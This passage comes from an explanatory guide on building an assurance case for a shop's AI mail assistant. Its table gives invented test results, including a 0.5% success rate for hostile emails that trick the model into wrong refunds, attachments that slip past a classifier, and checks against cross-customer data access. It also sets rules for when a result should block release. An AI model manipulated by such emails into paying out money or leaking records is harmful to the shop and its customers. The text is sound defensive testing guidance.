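| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, testing of AI systems | Technical specification, published in 2025 | Apply existing software-testing standards to AI; ISO has also begun work on a part about red teaming |

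None of these documents sets a pass mark for a mail assistant. The shop has to choose its own and justify it.

### An assurance case for the mail assistant

An assurance case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is secure enough for a stated use. Its remaining doubts belong in it too, so that whoever approves the release knows what the tests couldn't settle. The shop's overall claim might be that the assistant can answer customer mail without giving outsiders more than a tolerable sum or anyone else's data. With invented test results, the argument could look like this:

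| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Without an employee's approval, no order receives more than $50 in refunds, and money goes only to the original card | A proof of the cap; ten million hostile calls, some of them simultaneous, with no violation | The payment provider may handle an unusual request differently |
| The model receives order records only for the verified sender | Code review; tests in which one test customer requests another's orders through every tool | Someone may have taken over a customer's mailbox; documents in the store may contain personal data |
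| Fewer than 1% of hostile emails lead to a wrong refund request | 15 successes with 3,000 different emails, which testers wrote after an adaptive search had shown what works | Attackers may find better texts; the supplier may change the model |
| A malicious attachment can't damage the shop's files | An adaptive search for files that evade the classifier; penetration test of the isolated viewer | An employee may save the file and open it elsewhere |
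| Honest customers still get their refunds | 94 of 100 honest test claims went through | The test claims may be simpler than real ones |

The first two claims don't depend on how the language model behaves, so the case for release should rest on them as far as possible. The fourth claim relies mainly on the viewer, because some files will get past the classifier.

### Results that should block release

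A single violation of an exact rule should block release. If one hostile call in ten million pays $51 on an order without approval, the code is wrong, and an attacker who finds that call can repeat it. A programmer can fix the cause, and release can wait until the tests pass again.

For failures of the model, the shop should compare the likely harm with a limit it set before testing. Suppose the owner accepts a loss of $300 a day. The release should wait, because although the 15 successes in 3,000 attempts give a rate of 0.5% and an expected loss of $250 a day, the 95% upper bound on the rate is nearly 0.8%, or about $385 a day. The shop could test more emails to narrow the estimate, lower the cap again, or limit the day's total refunds.

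One successful attack should also block release if it causes irreversible harm that only the model's good behaviour prevents. If the model can read every customer's record and send replies, and it receives 1,000 hostile emails a day, a success rate of 0.05% would leak somebody's data about every two days. Further training might make the leaks rarer, but the shop should first restrict what the model can read. If the assistant can't do the task under that restriction, the shop should give it to employees or conventional code.

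Approval also has to lapse when the evidence for it no longer applies. After a change of language model, the tester has to repeat the search and the honest claims, but the tests of the refund cap and the access check remain valid. The assistant can keep running in the meantime only if the shop could tolerate the worst outcome those limits allow.
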